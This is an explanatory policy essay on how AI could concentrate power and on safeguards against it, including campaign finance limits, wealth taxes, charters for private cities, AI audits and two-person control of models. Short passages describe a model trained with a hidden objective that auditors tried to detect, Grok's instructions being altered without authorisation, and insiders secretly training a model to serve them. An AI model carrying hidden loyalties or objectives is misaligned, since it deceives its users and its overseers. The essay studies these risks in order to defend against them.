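"Catastrophic" also covered very different outcomes: permanent authoritarian rule, more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of over $100 billion. Elon Musk's fortune alone fell by more than six times that amount in seven weeks of 2026. Some of the specialists' comments were about markets rather than tyranny. One specialist pointed out that ten companies made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and another expected big firms to squeeze out new AI labs.

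Only about 80 of the specialists claimed expertise in power centralisation, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. That range reflects differences among respondents, but not the chance that they are all too worried. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned about AI, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ratings are good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power about as seriously as AI-enabled weapons, but weak evidence that the chance of catastrophe is close to 18%.

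### Does concentrated power have to end in catastrophe?

The East India Company and Standard Oil had enormous power, and governments eventually brought both under control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power alone is not enough to establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost every realistic way of regaining control over the direction of their civilisation.

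The zone's owner could easily harm its residents, who could do little about it themselves. But they make up only about one in 80,000 of the world's people, so a global catastrophe would also require this kind of rule to spread. Even a thousand such zones would hold just over 1% of humanity, and each would be inside a country that might take it back. The owners would need to win over or overpower those countries, and then stay in control after the people who had helped them died or changed their minds. AI might make both possible, but the evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence that AI can replace workers or watch residents.

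A large state that had merged with its leading AI company would already rule hundreds of millions of people and command an army, and no host country could shut it down. It would still have to defeat its opponents at home, keep its own AI under control and outlast rival powers. But because it would not first have to conquer a state, it is a more plausible route to permanent rule than a billionaire's private city.

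## Which safeguards could keep private wealth and AI companies accountable?

Chinese regulators took a lot of power away from Jack Ma in 2020 and 2021, but the Chinese public gained none of it. A safeguard that weakens billionaires by strengthening a president could also leave the public with no more power, and could make it easier for a state to merge with its leading AI company. Better safeguards would give power to voters, courts or many independent owners. Reformers would also have to overcome people who are already powerful enough to block these safeguards.

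### Can the law limit political spending?

Brazil capped spending in its 2016 mayoral elections. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) uses a sudden jump in the caps to compare similar towns with stricter and looser limits. Stricter limits led more candidates to run, made the pool of candidates less wealthy, and reduced the number of incumbents who won re-election. This is evidence against the common objection that caps protect incumbents, who are already well known. But stricter limits produced no significant short-term improvement in areas such as health and education.

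Congress could not copy Brazil under the US Supreme Court's current reading of the Constitution. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the court let Congress limit donations to candidates, but not spending by candidates or by people acting independently of them. *Citizens United* (2010) gave corporations the same right to spend independently. Overturning only *Citizens United* would therefore still let Elon Musk spend unlimited amounts of his own money on elections, as long as he acted independently of candidates.

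In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to limit campaign money. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the justices voted six to three to strike down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. They held that limits on campaign money can be justified only by the aim of preventing the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of it. Evidence that donors get better access to politicians can't justify a limit, however strong it is.

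*There Is No “Ending” Citizens United Without Supreme Court Expansion* (Balls & Strikes, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan calculated in dissent that a donor who may give a candidate $7,000 can now also give the national party up to $551,300 to pay that candidate's bills. The majority pointed out that parties had lost ground to outside groups, which is a reasonable point because a party has to satisfy many donors and voters, while a super PAC may have to satisfy only one person. The article proposes adding justices to the court, but the sitting president would choose them.

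Some states are trying to get around the court. In November 2026 Montana voters approved Initiative 194 by nearly two to one, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). The measure removes political spending from the powers that Montana grants to companies, unions and non-profits. It exempts individuals and political action committees. *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tom Moore, who devised the legal theory, accepts that the measure won't stop Musk "from writing a big fat check" but expects it to stop donors from hiding behind non-profits.

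Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, told Osmonbekov that the measure would fail because states can't make companies give up constitutional rights in exchange for incorporating. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier Montana ban in 2012, and opponents sued over the new ban within days of the vote. In *Citizens United and the judge hearing Mont. ban on corporate political money*, O'Brien (2026) reports that the judge in the case has ruled in favour of such a ban before. Hawaii passed a similar law in May. In *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, Wing (2026) expects that law to take effect in July 2027 unless a court blocks it.

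Even if these laws survive, they may do little to reduce the power of billionaires. They would stop a union from spending its own funds on a campaign but still allow a billionaire to spend a personal fortune. Maine's cap on donations to super PACs is better aimed at that power. A federal appeals court heard arguments over the cap in July (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). But a billionaire could get around such a cap by buying advertisements directly.

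A constitutional amendment would be a more secure solution. Congressman Joe Neguse's *Neguse, Schiff, McGovern, and Lee Introduce Constitutional Amendment to Overturn Citizens United* (2025) announced one that would let Congress and the states limit corporate political spending. It would need two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so 13 states could block it. On 4 December 2026 Common Dreams' *House Democrat Pitches New Plan to Scrap Citizens United* (2026) reported a proposal by Representative Chris Deluzio to use ordinary law to remove the Supreme Court's jurisdiction over campaign spending. President Trump could veto such a law, and a later Congress could use the same method to stop the court from protecting the press.

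### Public money and disclosure

Public funding is easier to defend in court because it adds money to campaigns instead of limiting it. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen found in 2022 that the programme increased the number of donors by about 350% and attracted more candidates. Vouchers can replace a rich donor's cheques but not the donor's friends and introductions, which the donor-death study suggests are worth more.

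Public money also can't keep up with a billionaire's spending. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups outspent them. Voters may not want to pay for public funding either. LAist's *Prop 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding* (Yu, 2026) reports that Californians rejected Proposition 4 in November 2026, leaving in place a ban on public funding for most state and local candidates, and that critics doubted the measure would work.

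The Supreme Court accepts disclosure, and in the June ruling it treated it as a good alternative to limits. But the rules leave gaps. The last reports before the 2026 election covered donations only up to 14 October. Cameron cites a CNBC analysis that found 22 super PACs had formed in the final ten weeks and spent about $637 million, so many voters cast their ballots before they could learn who had paid. Non-profits can also give to super PACs without naming their own donors. Arizona voters passed a law in 2022 that makes large campaign spenders trace money to its original source, but a federal bill with a similar aim failed in the Senate that year.

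Disclosure doesn't restrain a donor who is happy to spend openly, as Musk was. It also doesn't reveal threats to spend money if a politician refuses to comply. And a public list of opposition donors could help a president who wants to punish them.

### A tax that is harder to escape

In a 2024 report for the G20 group of large economies, the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax every year. Income tax would count toward that minimum, so someone worth €10 billion who had paid €20 million in income tax would owe another €180 million. Zucman estimated that the tax would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year worldwide.

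If every country charged this minimum tax, people could not avoid it by moving abroad. A country acting alone can get some of the same effect by taxing people for several years after they leave. A French version of the proposal, which applied to fortunes above €100 million, would have taxed them for five years. France's National Assembly approved it in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June. In October, the Assembly voted down a similar tax by 228 to 172.

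One objection was that founders of young companies can be rich on paper but have little cash. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said he could not pay. Zucman suggested that such founders pay in shares. That would solve the cash problem, but it would make the government a part-owner of companies it regulates.

In 2024 the G20 promised only to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively. The United States opposed a global minimum tax on billionaires under Joe Biden, and Trump has been more hostile to international tax agreements. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for multinational companies, but in January 2026, after pressure from Washington, they exempted American companies from its main parts. A minimum tax on billionaires could easily end up with a similar exemption for Americans, who hold most of the largest fortunes.

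Zucman's tax would leave large fortunes large, even if every country adopted it. A fortune that grows by 8% a year doubles in about 9 years, and with a further 2% tax on wealth it would double in about 12. The tax would make the very rich contribute more to public budgets, but they would still have plenty to spend on politics.

Stricter rules on selling citizenship would mainly make it harder for fugitives and people under sanctions to travel, and would do very little about tax. Since the end of 2025, EU law has allowed the suspension of visa-free travel for countries that sell passports to people with no genuine link to them. Small countries that rely on income from these sales oppose such measures. A complete ban would hurt buyers who need a refuge from their own governments, so better background checks seem preferable to a ban.

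### What should a private city's charter guarantee?

Future residents of a zone can't negotiate its charter because they haven't arrived yet, so the national law that allows the zone has to protect them from the start.

The first elections could have a fixed date, perhaps five years after the first residents arrive, so that the company could not postpone them as Próspera's company can. Residents would also need enough seats on the council to amend the charter.

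Taking power from a company does not always give it to residents. In 1967 Florida let Disney control a special district around its theme park by having landowners elect the board. In 2023, after Disney criticised a state law on teaching about sexuality and gender, the state let the governor appoint the board instead. Hardly anyone lived in the district, but in a zone with thousands of residents, the same change would have left them without a local vote.

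A right of appeal to national courts would let a homeowner challenge the operator before judges it does not pay. Investors object that national courts may be slow, corrupt or under political control, and the removal of judges in Honduras supports their concern. A charter could send commercial disputes to arbitration and still let residents take disputes about homes, charges and basic rights to a public court.

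If a company's legal privileges have an end date, the government must periodically decide whether to renew them. Parliament had to renew the East India Company's charter every 20 years, and it used two of those renewals to end the company's trading monopolies. It did not always use renewal to limit the company's power.

Investors might lose less from an end date than they would claim. If they discount future income at 10% a year and expect the same income every year, the first 25 years provide 91% of the value of an income that lasts forever. If they expect income to grow by 5% a year, that share falls to 69%. The operator of a fast-growing city would resist an end date much harder. It might also stop maintaining the city near the end, unless the government promised to buy the buildings and equipment at a fair price.

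These protections have little legal force today. Honduras has no valid zone law, and American "freedom cities" would need an act of Congress. Governments have the most bargaining power before they grant a charter. Adding protections later could expose them to a very expensive treaty claim.

### Can outsiders see what an AI company is doing?

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

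Both deadlines depend on the company noticing the incident. An outside auditor could stage a harmless break-in by AI agents and time how long the company takes to detect it.

Auditors may be lenient if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution on several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

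AI auditors also need enough access to the models they examine. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that regulation often arrives after developers have already made the choices that matter, which is a good reason to audit models before release.

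Companies object that audits could expose trade secrets and give thieves another way to steal a model. A government could also use audits to punish a company it dislikes, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing with its supply-chain powers. Legislators could reduce that risk by licensing several independent auditors and letting companies challenge their findings in court. The EU can already test some models itself, but a national audit requirement in the United States still depends on Congress passing the FRONTIER Act.

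### Who can give the model orders?

80,000 Hours considers two protections fairly practical: audits that look for hidden loyalties in a model, and internal security that stops insiders from secretly training it to serve them. Outside audits are only occasional, so an insider could alter a model between them. To guard against this, a company could, for example, require people from two separate teams to approve every change to a model's training or instructions, and keep a record that neither team can delete.

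In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation, and promised stricter reviews. Such reviews can restrain an employee, but are much less effective against an owner who can fire the reviewers. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove a protection when it becomes inconvenient. Legal requirements would be harder to remove, but no US law appears to require two people to approve a change to a chatbot's instructions, though California protects employees who report serious dangers.

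Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must refuse clearly illegal ones. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If such training worked reliably, it could protect people from abuses of power by presidents as well as by company owners.

It is hard to decide which orders an AI model should refuse as unlawful. A model that followed every law would enforce unjust ones, but letting it refuse whenever it disagreed would give it unaccountable power. A short list of orders to refuse, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters or defy a final court ruling, would be easier to test and agree on. Congress could require any AI the military buys to refuse these orders, but it has not done so. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" does not formally conflict with such a list, but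 it would let the department decide what is lawful.

### Sharing compute and profits

Public compute would let universities and small companies run advanced AI without depending on a few large firms. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, and a small pilot began in 2024. Anthropic's compute commitments are about 300 times larger. A public system of the recommended size could support independent safety research but could not compete with the big companies. An independent body would also need to decide who gets access, because an administration could otherwise deny it to its critics.

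A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, with thresholds based on a company's share of world output. For example, a company could promise 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profit above that. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined economy of $672 trillion, an AI company with $100 billion in profit would pay nothing, while a monopoly with $10 trillion in profit would pay about $720 billion. The clause is therefore useful mainly if competition fails.

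An AI company might not keep a promise to limit its investors' returns. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Only a law, or a contract that outsiders can enforce, would be likely to hold once the sums became large.

A public wealth fund could own shares and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska has done this with its oil revenue since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. A national fund would need a payment rule that a president could not change alone, especially if many people lived on the dividend.

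The United States has made only a small start on wider ownership. A 2025 law gives children born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 in it. A larger public fund could buy shares in AI companies, but the public would get income and very little control where founders hold shares with extra votes.

### Who could block these safeguards?

| Safeguard | Who gains power if it works | Who can block it |
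| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on campaign spending | Voters and less wealthy candidates | The Supreme Court |
| Minimum tax on the very rich | Legislatures that decide how to spend it | Legislatures, and the United States in international talks |
| Charter protections | Residents and courts | The operator and the government it negotiates with |
| Independent AI audits | Courts, legislators and the public, if they see the results | Congress or the president |
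| Two-person control of models | Staff and outside inspectors | Founders who control the company |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Anyone a ruler might use force against | The president, military leaders and developers |
| Public wealth fund | Citizens, if the payment rule is secure | Legislatures and large shareholders |

Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation will be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. As an alternative, they propose that the producers of information bargain jointly. This also needs government help, because it could break competition law unless officials allow it.

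Powerful people sometimes support limits on power because, as 80,000 Hours points out, most of them would lose if a rival took over. Anthropic's leaders, for example, have funded a campaign for stricter AI rules that would bind both Anthropic and OpenAI. This reason to accept limits is strongest while nobody knows which company will lead. A company already far ahead would gain much less from rules that also restrained its rivals, and would have more money to spend on blocking those rules.
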